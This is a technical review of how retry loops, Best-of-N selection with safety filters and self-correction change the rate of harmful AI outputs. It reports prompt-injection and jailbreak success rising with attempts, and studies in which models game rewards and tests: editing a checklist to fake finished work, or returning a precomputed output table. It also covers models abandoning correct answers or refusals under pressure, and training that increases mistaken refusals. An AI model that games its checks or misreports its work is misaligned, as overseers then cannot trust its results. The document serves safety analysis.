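Most published figures on repeated attempts concern agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection. An attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file, and the test measures whether an agent that reads it follows the instruction. This differs from a test of refusal because the user has asked for something legitimate, and the agent fails by obeying someone else. The results are still useful for seeing how risk grows with repeated attempts, since they give success rates for one attempt and for many under the same conditions.

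*Technical Blog*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers took five malicious tasks, such as sending a security code to a stranger or running a harmful script, and attempted each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25. If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, practically all of them would have succeeded within 25. A fifth still failed, so some attacks must have had little or no chance against the agent while others worked nearly every time.

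A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, reports how often attacks hijacked a model, by number of attempts. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with 15. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2% for the best model from another developer and between 24% and 53% for most other developers' models.

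A harder test in the same document used an automated attacker that had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models and then made 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Fable 5.1, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, and 31 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. Against Opus 5, 2.68% of attempts succeeded, and 27 scenarios had at least one success. The success rate per attempt was more than three times as high for Fable 5.1, but the number of scenarios with at least one success in 200 attempts was similar for both models. Additional safeguards that look for hidden instructions reduced that number to 18 for Fable 5.1 and 11 for Opus 5.

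Repeated attempts also raised the success rate of attacks on two older models. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reported no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model worked through a graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th.

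The next table compares these results with the ceiling, 1 − (1 − ASR@1)^N, which they would reach if every case were equally easy to attack.

| Hijacking test | One attempt | More attempts | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 3.6% at 10 | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.4% | 4.8% at 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
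| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks | 57% | 80% at 25 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding scenarios | 9.3% | 78% at 200 | over 99.9% |

When one attempt rarely succeeds, the success rate after ten attempts is close to the upper limit for that many attempts. After 100 or 200 attempts, it is far below the limit for that number, because the easy cases have already produced a harmful answer and the hard ones remain.

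*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition whose attacks fed into the Gray Swan benchmark. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The number of successes against each model grew in a nearly straight line with the number of attempts. This is consistent with the flattening curves above because the competition counted every success, including repeats on the same weak scenario, while ASR@N counts each scenario once.

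Published figures on refusals mostly don't show how the chance of a harmful answer grows with repeated attempts. Anthropic's September system card describes sending 61 malicious requests to its models in Claude Code, a coding agent, ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time on average, without the extra safeguards that may apply in the finished product. Ten runs per request are enough to calculate how many of the 61 got past the model at least once, but Anthropic published only the average. If the same six requests got through every time and the others never did, that share would be about 10%. If every request had the same 9.7% chance on each run, it would be about 64%. A developer whose loop makes ten attempts would need to know which figure is closer.

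### How far training can lower the curve

Training can make a model much more resistant to repeated attempts. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) starts from a weakness in how models represent refusal. A model's intermediate results are long lists of numbers, and researchers can treat a pattern in these numbers as a direction in space. Removing a single such direction often stops a model from refusing. In Llama3-8B, this raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 2.5% to 92%.

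Their training method is meant to give the model several independent ways to refuse. In each round, they found a direction that controls refusal, blocked it and all those found earlier, and trained the model to refuse harmful requests anyway while keeping its usual answers to harmless ones. They ran ten rounds and kept the version that best resisted attacks on a separate set of requests.

Coalson and Hong measured the effect on repeated attempts by running Hughes and colleagues' attack with up to 7,200 attempts per request. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received at least one harmful answer.

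| Model | 1,200 attempts | 3,600 attempts | 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, original | 91.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama2-7B, after training | 8.4% | 12.7% | 14.0% |
| Gemma2-2B, original | 73.9% | 81.3% | 82.0% |
| Gemma2-2B, after training | 7.5% | 11.1% | 12.0% |

Other training methods also lowered the curve, so the large reduction is not unique to the new method. On Llama2-7B, the new method was clearly the best, as four rival methods ended between 20% and 58% at 7,200 attempts. On Gemma2-2B, two of the four did slightly better than the new method, at 8% and 10%, one tied with it, and one reached 48%.

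One drawback was more mistaken refusals. On 50 of the harmless XSTest prompts, Llama2-7B's answer rate fell from 72% to 46%, and Gemma2-2B's fell from 98% to 88%. Rival methods usually caused even more mistaken refusals, and one left Llama2-7B answering only 10% of these prompts. A developer who used this method and added a retry loop to recover from mistaken refusals would have more of them to correct.

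These are small models without step-by-step reasoning, and Coalson and Hong tested repeated attempts on only two of them. The training also protects some models less well when testers supply the opening words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. In that test, the trained Llama3-8B still gave harmful answers to more than 80% of harmful requests.

### Loops of three to ten attempts

Most of this evidence comes from budgets of 25 to 10,000 attempts, while the summary program makes five. The formula for ASR@N applies at any budget, but the numbers measured at large budgets say surprisingly little about small ones. If the attempts are independent and ASR@N is known, then for a smaller budget n, ASR@n must be at least

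1 − (1 − ASR@N)^(n/N).

GPT-4o's success rate of 89% after 10,000 attempts means only that its rate after five is at least 0.1%. The true figure could be close to that if nearly all requests had a small chance of getting a harmful answer, or much higher if the harmful answers came mainly from a few weak requests.

The unchanged-request experiment is more informative because it allowed fewer attempts. If half of the requests produced a harmful answer within 100 attempts, then at least 3.4% would do so within five and 6.7% within ten. These minimums apply when every request has the same probability p of producing a harmful answer on each attempt. If p were instead 5% for half of the requests and 0 for the rest, the result at 100 attempts would be practically the same, but 11% of requests would produce a harmful answer within five attempts and 20% within ten. Both cases are compatible with the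 finding that none of the 50 requests produced a harmful answer on a single attempt.

The single-attempt rate is a better starting point for a short loop. If each attempt has the same chance of producing a harmful answer, N attempts can multiply that rate by at most N, even if the attempts are correlated. In Coalson and Hong's tests without any attack, the five original models gave harmful answers to between 1% and 2.5% of 200 harmful requests. Five attempts under the same conditions could therefore raise the rate to at most 5% to 12.5%, depending on the model. After the new training, none of the five models gave a harmful answer to any of the 200 requests. With only 200 requests, the true rate could still be up to about 1.5%, which could rise to about 7.5% after five attempts.

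Loops tend to come closest to this maximum with the safest models, although the success rate itself stays low. In the hijacking tests, ten attempts multiplied the success rate by nine for Opus 5, which almost always resisted a single attack, and by seven for Opus 4.5. Weaker models fail more often on the first attempt, so their rate has less room to grow. In another experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a known jailbreak prompt succeeded on 32% of requests to Vicuna-7B with one response per request and on 66% with five, roughly doubling the rate.

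The power law doesn't work for short loops because it describes the requests that take the most attempts to succeed, whereas a short loop gets most of its harmful answers from requests that succeed easily. Feng and colleagues used a Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. For these values, the correct ASR@5 is 29%, but the large-N formula gives 11%. Their correction for small budgets replaces N with N + β + (α − 1)/2 and gives 29%. A tester hardly needs a formula for the distribution at five attempts, though, because they can easily send each request 10 or 20 times and measure the rate directly.

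ASR@N also overstates the harm from a loop that stops at the first acceptable answer, because it counts a request as a success if any of the N answers is harmful, while the loop returns only one. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of a harmful answer, a 4% chance of a harmless answer that passes the accept test and a 95% chance of a refusal. With five attempts, ASR@5 is 4.9% and the loop returns a harmful answer 4.5% of the time. With 100 attempts, ASR@100 is 63%, but the loop returns a harmful answer only 20% of the time, because a harmless answer usually comes first.

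The large-budget results matter again when users can run the loop as often as they like. Someone who submits the same request 20 times to a program that makes up to five attempts per request gets up to 100 attempts, and can search the returned answers for a harmful one. A limit on attempts per request doesn't prevent this unless the program also recognizes repeated requests.

All of these estimates assume that the chance of a harmful answer, p, is the same on every attempt. That is reasonable for resampling, but a loop that rewords the request or reports an error changes the prompt, which may change p. Such changes can matter more than the number of attempts. In the CAISI tests, 25 repetitions raised the success of existing attacks from 57% to 80%. On a different set of tasks, replacing the strongest standard attack with one that experts had designed for the model raised success from 11%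 to 81%. Rewording by an ordinary loop, without an expert, would probably have a smaller effect, but it could still raise the chance of a harmful answer above the estimate based on the original wording.

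## Sampling many answers, filtering them and picking the best

The summary program's parser can't distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones, so one remedy is to add a safety filter, a classifier that scores how safe each answer looks. The loop then accepts only answers that score above a threshold. This helps, but filters make mistakes, and each additional attempt is another chance for one.

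### A filter in an ordinary retry loop

Suppose a model refuses a certain harmful request 95% of the time, gives a harmful answer 4% of the time and a harmless answer 1% of the time. The loop retries after every refusal. A developer then adds a filter that rejects 90% of the harmful answers and none of the harmless ones, and the loop also retries after each rejection.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of returning a harmful answer, no filter | Same, with filter |
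|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 18% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 80% | 22% |
| no limit | 80% | 29% |

The filter is worth having however many attempts are allowed, but the reduction in risk shrinks from tenfold with one attempt to less than threefold with no limit. With the filter, each attempt has a 0.4% chance of returning a harmful answer and a 1% chance of returning a harmless one. Retrying doesn't change that ratio, so 0.4/1.4, or 29%, of the returned answers are harmful regardless of the limit.

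Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same point about programs that resample code until it passes a set of tests. If the tests sometimes accept faulty code, resampling cannot lower the rate at which they accept it, which limits the whole program's accuracy however many attempts it makes. When they penalized faulty solutions, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

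### Choosing among the answers that pass

Some systems don't stop at the first answer that passes. They collect several and compare them:

1. Draw N answers to the same request.
2. Drop every answer that the safety filter scores below its threshold.
3. Score the remaining answers with a reward model, which developers train on human preferences to predict how good people would find an answer.
4. Return the answer with the highest score, or nothing if no answer passed the filter.

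This method is Best-of-N sampling with a filter applied before the ranking. It never alters the request, unlike the jailbreak that Hughes and colleagues tested. It also treats refusals differently from a retry loop. A refusal is a safe answer, so it normally passes the filter and is ranked with the others. A harmful answer is picked only if it passes the filter and outscores every refusal and every other safe answer.

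*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the returned answer passes the filter but is unsafe. This can happen without an attacker. The paper attributes it to contamination, where the filter lets unsafe answers through, and amplification, where the ranking then makes those answers more likely to be picked. A plain retry loop with a filter has contamination but no amplification, because it does not rank answers.

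### The odds that an unsafe answer wins

Pick any reward score t. Let a be the chance that a single draw is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let u be the chance that a single draw is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t. If at least one of the N answers is of the unsafe kind and none is of the safe kind, the pipeline must return an unsafe answer. Wachi and colleagues get their lower bound from this:

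P(safety hacking) ≥ (1 − a)^N − (1 − a − u)^N.

In the reverse situation, where a safe answer scores above t and no unsafe one does, the pipeline must return a safe answer, so

P(safety hacking) ≤ 1 − (1 − u)^N + (1 − a − u)^N.

Both bounds hold for every t, and the most informative t can differ between them.

In their example, 1% of draws are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer the model could write. Setting t to the highest possible safe score makes a = 0 and u = 0.01. The lower bound on the pipeline's failure rate is then 1 − 0.99^N, which is 4.9% with five draws, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500.

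A pipeline can also get safer under the same formulas. Suppose instead that 5% of draws are safe answers that outscore every unsafe one. Setting t to the highest possible unsafe score makes u = 0 and a = 0.05, so the chance of failure is at most 0.95^N, or about 0.6% with 100 draws.

Most real cases lie between these two, with safe and unsafe answers overlapping in score. What matters at large N is then which group produces more of the extremely high scores, or in statistical terms, which has the heavier upper tail. Wachi and colleagues proved that the chance of safety hacking approaches 100% if some threshold t, which can change with N, satisfies

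N × a(t) → 0 and N × u(t) → ∞.

As N grows, the expected number of safe answers above the threshold approaches zero, while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit.

A simulation in the same paper separates the effect of ranking answers from the effect of drawing more of them. In it, 39% of draws were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. The unsafe answers were worse in quality, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large, so the model occasionally gave one a very high score. The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. When Wachi and colleagues made the errors equally large for both groups, safety hacking disappeared by 32 draws. When they instead picked at random among the answers that passed, it stayed near its starting rate however many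 answers they drew.

### Why an accurate filter can still fail

Developers usually judge a filter by its average error, which is a poor guide to its errors on the few answers ranked highest. Wachi and colleagues show this with a model that can give only two answers, one safe and one unsafe. The filter passes both, and the reward model scores the unsafe one slightly higher. If the unsafe answer comes up once in 1,000 draws, the filter is right 99.9% of the time and the reward model's average error can be arbitrarily small. Yet with about 3,000 draws, the pipeline has a 95% chance of returning the unsafe answer. If the unsafe answer were ten times rarer, the pipeline would need about ten times as many draws to reach the same probability.

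A filter with higher average accuracy can still let through more unsafe answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) compared two models that score harm, using 1,000 responses that already had safety labels. The paper's own model labeled 97% of the responses correctly but passed 8 of the 534 unsafe ones. The other model came from Safe RLHF, an earlier method that trains a language model with separate scores for helpfulness and harm. It was only 58% accurate because it flagged 422 of the 466 safe responses, but it passed none of the unsafe ones. Used as a filter, it would discard nine out of ten safe answers, and a loop built around it would use most of its attempts to replace them.

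### Limiting how strongly the pipeline selects

If extreme scores cause the trouble, a developer can stop them from deciding the outcome. Wachi and colleagues call this coverage control, because it keeps the final choice spread over the answers that passed the filter. Let κ be the share of unsafe answers among those that pass. Let C be the factor by which selection has raised an answer's probability, averaged over the answers finally returned. Picking at random among the answers that pass gives C = 1. For any selection method,

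|P(unsafe answer) − κ| ≤ √((C − 1) × κ × (1 − κ)).

The formula doesn't include the number of draws, so if C stays fixed, the limit holds however many answers are drawn. But the limit can be loose. With κ = 1% and C = 2, the chance of an unsafe answer can still be as high as 10.9%.

Their own method, constrained pessimistic sampling, caps the reward scores and picks an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores. In the simulation, a moderate setting kept safety hacking between 1.5% and 2.4% at every number of draws tested. With a setting that nearly always picked the top-scoring answer, safety hacking reached 15% at 8,192 draws.

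Making it likely that the samples include at least one acceptable answer does not remove the unsafe answers that pass the filter. If 9% of the answers that pass are unsafe, picking one at random returns an unsafe answer 9% of the time. Only a better filter or a ranking that places unsafe answers lower can reduce that figure.

### Filtering and ranking with real models

Wachi and colleagues then tested the pipeline on 714 adversarial prompts, sampling 256 answers to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A classifier from the HarmBench test collection served as the judge. They repeated the test with another reward model, Skywork, and with another filter, Google's ShieldGemma. The table gives the share of returned answers that passed the filter but that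 the judge labeled unsafe.

| Filter | Reward model | 1 draw | 256 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% |
| ShieldGemma | Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Whether more draws helped or hurt depended on the reward model. Both reward models ranked the same answers after the same filter, and with either one, every answer that passed was unsafe in only 1.6% of outcomes at 256 draws. The difference came from cases where both safe and unsafe answers passed. An unsafe answer ranked first in 11.7% of all outcomes with Beaver and in 5.3% with Skywork. Beaver comes from the Safe RLHF project, which trains its reward model on helpfulness and uses a separate model for harm. This may explain why Beaver scored some unsafe answers so highly.

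Amplification was more modest than in the simulation. Going from one draw to 256 raised the rate of unsafe answers by about half with Beaver, and most of the unsafe answers at 256 draws reflect contamination already present at one draw. For a loop of five or ten attempts, the quality of the filter would therefore probably matter more than the ranking. The rates exclude requests for which no answer passed, which became rarer with more draws. With ShieldGemma, the pipeline returned nothing for 14.2% of requests at one draw and 1.3% at 256. As a share of all requests, unsafe answers rose from roughly 10.4% to 14.6%, a somewhat larger increase than the table shows.

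The judge is another imperfect classifier, so some of these cases may be disagreements between two classifiers about borderline answers. A drawback of coverage control is that limiting selection also limits the benefit when the ranking favors safe answers. With Skywork at 256 draws, constrained pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the answer Skywork scored highest.

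The theory assumes that all N answers are independent draws from the same model with the same prompt, so it doesn't cover loops in which the model gets feedback on its last answer. Wachi and colleagues suspect that such loops could amplify a filter's errors more, but they did not test this.

### Putting harm into the ranking

A developer can also make harm part of the score. Pandit and colleagues give each answer a reward for helpfulness and a cost for estimated harm, and pick the answer with the highest value of

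reward − λ × max(0, cost − d),

where d is the highest cost the developer will tolerate and λ sets the size of the penalty above it. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and R, and that at least one of the N answers has a cost of d or less. If λ is at least R/ε, the chosen answer's cost can't exceed d + ε, because the penalty on any costlier answer would wipe out its whole reward. Here more draws help, since they make it more likely that at least one answer stays within the limit.

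The guarantee covers the estimated cost rather than the real harm, so an unsafe answer that the cost model scores as harmless receives no penalty, just as it would get past a filter. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that sampling more answers may stop helping when the estimates contain errors.

In their test, a human expert reviewed the answers that this method picked from ten candidates for each of 80 prompts. For the model they had trained with their own method, 76 of the picks (95%) were safe, and 73 were both safe and helpful. For a model trained with Safe RLHF, 49 (61%) were safe, and 44 were both. The test can't show how much picking the best of ten helped, because the two sets of candidates came from differently trained models and there was no comparison with single answers. On another set of prompts, single answers were safe 93.6% of the time for their model and 64.0% for the Safe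 RLHF model, so training could account for nearly the whole gap.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of ranking better in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*. They picked the highest-scoring of 20 answers from the same model, a version of Llama-3.2-3B, and changed only how much weight the score gave to harm. With no weight on harm, the models that evaluated the chosen answers rated them highly harmful. A weight calibrated on 2,000 other prompts made the chosen answers much safer, while larger weights reduced helpfulness and added little safety.

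But GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same picks differed little between the weights. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the rater, whose scores for helpfulness and harmlessness mostly rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the other evaluators). That is plausible, but without human ratings the size of the effect remains uncertain. Selection can also choose only among the answers the model writes. Even a very large weight lowered the average cost from −3.5 to just −4.5, where lower is safer, and no weight could reach a target of −5.

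### Rewriting the answers that fail

RAIL Guard, a commercial tool with open-source components, rewrites failed answers, which an ordinary loop would discard. It scores each answer from 0 to 10 on eight measures, including safety, privacy, fairness and transparency. If the overall score is below 7, a second model with safety training rewrites the answer using the scores as guidance, and the tool then scores the new version.

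In *RAIL Guard*, the tool's developers, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), collected 4,276 answers from four commercial models, of which 426 scored below 7. They tried three ways of fixing those 426, with up to three rounds each. Two of these were block-and-retry, which is plain resampling, and self-repair, in which the original model receives the scores and revises its own answer. A separate model rated usefulness from 1 to 5, and the failing answers started at 4.70.

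| Method | Reached a score of 7 | Usefulness afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Block-and-retry | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Self-repair by the original model | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Rewriting by a safety-trained model | 96.9% | 3.65 |

Rewriting nearly always reached the target, but it reduced usefulness by 22%. Self-repair kept the answers useful but fixed fewer of them. Of the 169 answers it failed to fix, 21 ended up with a lower score than they started with.

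The 96.9% is the share of answers that passed the tool's own scoring, not the share that were safe. Only 0.9% of the original 4,276 answers failed on safety, while 93% failed on transparency, which includes citing sources. A model that rewrites answers to satisfy a scoring system may learn nothing about harm that the system doesn't measure. Verma and colleagues also had no human readers check the scores.

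The loop seems to leave most refusals unchanged. Openly adversarial prompts produced fewer failing answers than ambiguous ones, and Verma and colleagues attribute this to the models refusing the adversarial prompts.

They also tested the tool on agents, where it checked each action before the agent carried it out. Across 1,600 runs, checking alone lowered the rate of unsafe actions from 10.6% to 7.7%. Letting the agent revise a blocked plan lowered it only slightly further, to 7.1%. With both steps, the agents completed about as many tasks as before, and none of the 31 revised plans replaced the blocked action with a different unsafe one.

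### What decides the direction

More attempts make a loop more dangerous if its rule for choosing answers favors harmful ones, and safer if it favors safe ones. The filter determines how many harmful answers the rule can choose from.

A loop that rejects every refusal can never select the most common safe response to a harmful request. Ranking summaries by completeness is almost as bad, because a single harmful answer that got past the filter would beat any number of refusals. By contrast, a heavy penalty on harm lets even a dull refusal beat a detailed harmful answer, provided that the cost model recognizes the harm.

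Using a general reward model to pick the best answer could make refusals more or less common. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people rate responses to requests with harmless or malicious motives. The participants preferred full compliance in both cases, so a reward model trained only on such ratings would favor harmful answers over refusals. But the six existing reward models tested in the study often favored outright refusals and undervalued partial answers that gave general information without usable details. A pipeline that ranked answers this way would tend to return a refusal even when one of its candidates was a safe partial answer, although partial answers drew less than half as much negative reaction from the participants as flat refusals did.

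## Self-correction when a refusal is reported back as a failure

Each attempt in a self-correction loop depends on the one before it, unlike in resampling, because each new prompt contains the last attempt and a message about what was wrong with it. The message steers the next attempt toward whatever the accept test requires.

Let r_k be the chance that attempt k is a refusal when all the earlier attempts were refusals and are still in the prompt. If every other response passes the accept test, the loop returns an answer within N attempts with probability

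1 − r_1 × r_2 × … × r_N.

Under resampling, the refusal rate is the same on every attempt. If that rate is 95%, three attempts produce an answer 14% of the time. If error messages instead lower the rate to 80% on the second attempt and 60% on the third, the loop produces an answer 54% of the time. But having an earlier refusal in the prompt might also make the model more likely to refuse again. If the rate rises to 99% after the first attempt, the loop produces an answer only 7% of the time, which makes resampling the riskier choice.

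Feedback can also change the content of the answers. Resampling doesn't change the proportion of answers that are harmful, but a message asking for more detail may increase it, because more detailed answers to harmful requests are often more dangerous.

### What an error message adds

A new sample may differ from the last one, but as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, nothing directs the model toward the error. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) gives an example from a text adventure game. The model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game could not carry out the second command. The program sent back the position of the faulty command and a list of commands the game would accept, and the model's next plan reached the goal.

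A failed attempt can also lead the model to repeat it, even when the feedback explains the error. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile app that asked a small model for a five-letter word. Stating the reason for a rejection ("word has 7 letters but we asked for 5") worked better than repeating the prompt, but the model often repeated the rejected word unless the prompt explicitly excluded it. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) reports that one model sent the same faulty call four times even though the error message named the missing fields.

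After a refusal, the failure message probably makes the model more likely to answer, while the earlier refusal in the prompt probably makes it more likely to refuse again.

### The summary program in three rounds

Suppose the developer of the summary program replaces plain resampling with self-correction. The program keeps the conversation, adds the parser's error message and asks for a corrected version. The rounds for the chemical spill bulletin might go like this.

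In the first round, the model replies that it cannot help with hazardous chemicals. The parser finds no title, date or list of main points, so the program reports "required field missing" for all three. That message does not address the model's stated reason for refusing.

In the second round, the model returns valid JSON with a title, a date and an empty list of main points. The program requires at least one, so it rejects the answer and reports "required field missing" again, this time only for the list.

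The error message in the third round specifies exactly the part the model had left out. The model writes the main points, the summary passes, and the program files it.

This mistaken refusal was worth overcoming, but the program would have sent exactly the same messages if the document had been instructions for making the chemical. The model could also have refused all three times.

*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends that software use rules to classify a failure before asking again, which this program does not do. This step would prevent the misleading message, as long as "refusal" is one of the categories.

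### Rising scores and gamed tasks in 2024

Research on self-correction has mostly studied reward hacking, in which a system raises a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, used one model both as an author, which revised college application essays, and as a judge, which scored them from 1 to 10 and suggested changes. They began with 23 human-written essays and ran five rounds of revision in four settings, which produced 92 sequences of essays per model. Three human raters scored each version using the same criteria as the judge.

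With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores stalled and then fell in the last round. When the same model scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The inflation was clear only when author and judge saw the same amount of history. With GPT-4, the inflation was milder, and the human scores for its essays rose again in the later rounds.

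A parser has no history, so it can't drift the way this judge can. The finding matters more for loops where the model that writes the answers also decides, in the same conversation, whether they are good or safe enough.

*Honesty to Subterfuge* (McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reflection could uncover behavior that a model almost never shows on a single attempt. In one task, the model had a checklist of research work it had not done, and it could earn a high reward only by editing the checklist so that the work looked finished. After each low reward, the model reflected on how to do better and tried again, with its earlier attempts and reflections still in the prompt.

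GPT-4o-mini gamed this task in 2% of runs with reflection but in none of 10,000 independent attempts. Even if its true single-attempt rate were 0.03%, about the highest rate consistent with those 10,000 attempts, it would need 67 independent attempts to reach 2%. For other models, reflection raised the rate from just above zero to as much as 97%. Resampling can multiply a single-attempt rate by at most the number of attempts, but this limit doesn't apply to a loop with feedback.

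These tasks offered no honest way to succeed, so a low reward was effectively a hint to try something else. Many of the runs were also less sinister than they appear from the numbers, because the model was trying to do the unfinished work after being told in the prompt that it was too late. No model using reflection alone gamed the most extreme task, which required editing its own reward function. Still, a retry loop that never accepts a refusal has the same structure, because a model that is right to refuse cannot pass the test by refusing.

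### A hundred steps of code

Later models show similar problems over longer runs. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, a team at Weco AI gave agents 100 steps to improve a piece of code. The agents ran on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, and after each step they saw the result of a public test that took little compute. The team then scored the code with a more realistic private test. For 43 GPU kernels (small programs that run on graphics processors), the public test timed the kernel alone, and the private test timed the training of a whole model that used it.

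The public score improved while the private score did not in 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the runs on ten algorithm problems. The gap between task success rates on the public and private tests grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

"Reward hacking" here includes honest improvements that were too narrow to help the whole model. The agents also kept their best-scoring versions, much as a filter-and-rank pipeline does, and the team did not compare the agents with 100 independent attempts. Some of the growth may therefore come from selection rather than feedback.

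Self-critique did not reliably reduce gaming. When the agents reviewed their own history for signs of gaming, the gaming rate on the kernel tasks fell from 78.5% to about 60% in two versions of the method and did not improve in two others. On the algorithm problems, one version raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same team, had coding agents build 30 larger programs, using visible tests for feedback and hidden tests for the real score. More steps did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then selected a table of precomputed outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Such blatant exploits were rare, and most failures came from features that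 worked separately but not together. The summary program does something similar in its second round, when it rejects a safe partial summary because a field is empty.

Loops don't always make reward hacking worse. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a program repeatedly rewrote the agents' scaffolds and selected new versions by their scores. Reward hacking on kernel tasks declined from one selected agent to the next, although the scores did not measure it. The designers had deliberately used separate signals to guide each agent's work and to select agents.

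*ImpossibleBench* (2025) estimates a smaller effect from feedback. Its coding tasks have tests that conflict with the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% and the pass rate on ordinary tasks from 80% to 83%. The increase in cheating includes the effect of having more attempts.

### Asking a model to reconsider

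Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. If a model gives up a correct answer because someone objects, it might give up a correct refusal for the same reason.

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, asked six older models whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fake. A follow-up of "Are you sure? Please reconsider your answer" changed 4% to 11% of the answers, depending on the model. A follow-up that contradicted the model's answer changed 15.5% to 34% of them, and average accuracy fell from 60.4% to 54.2%.

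Half of the reviews were genuine. On average, the models called 59.8% of them genuine at first, 62.8% after the neutral question and 70.9% after the contradiction. The figure was 65.8% when the models listed reasons for and against their answer before deciding again, so reconsidering shifted the answers even when no one disagreed.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Jittham gives the average shift under contradiction as 12.8 points, but the results for the six models average 11.2. The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. If 19.4% of judgments went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, accuracy should have dropped by about 13 points, roughly twice the reported amount. People perform only slightly better than chance on this task, so there was little basis for confidence in the models' first answers.

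A larger experiment suggests that this last point matters a great deal. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, had a scripted user push eight newer models toward a chosen answer for three turns. With reasoning switched off, the models' final answers agreed with the user at very different rates:

| What the user pushed for | Final answers that agreed |
|---|---|
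| A wrong answer to a factual question | 1.3% |
| An exact value for something unknowable | 8.0% |
| One side of a contested policy question | 13.1% |
| A wrong answer to a puzzle that is hard to check | 29.7% |
| A personal choice | 77.0% |

Developers train models not to invent figures or take sides in politics, but endorsing a personal choice breaks no rule. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, so the 8% and 13% are probably better guides to refusals than the 77%. At the maximum reasoning setting, the two models that Yang and colleagues retested never gave in on the hard puzzles. Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than plain repetition, which is the only kind of pressure most retry loops apply.

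### Do refusals give way in the same loops?

Whether one of these loops involves a refusal, an essay score or a coding test, an outside signal reports a failure, the model sees its failed attempt, and the easiest way to remove the signal may not be the right one. In *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that when a program's checks required it, coding agents produced content that they refuse to produce when asked directly. The study's tests were built to provoke this behavior and do not measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

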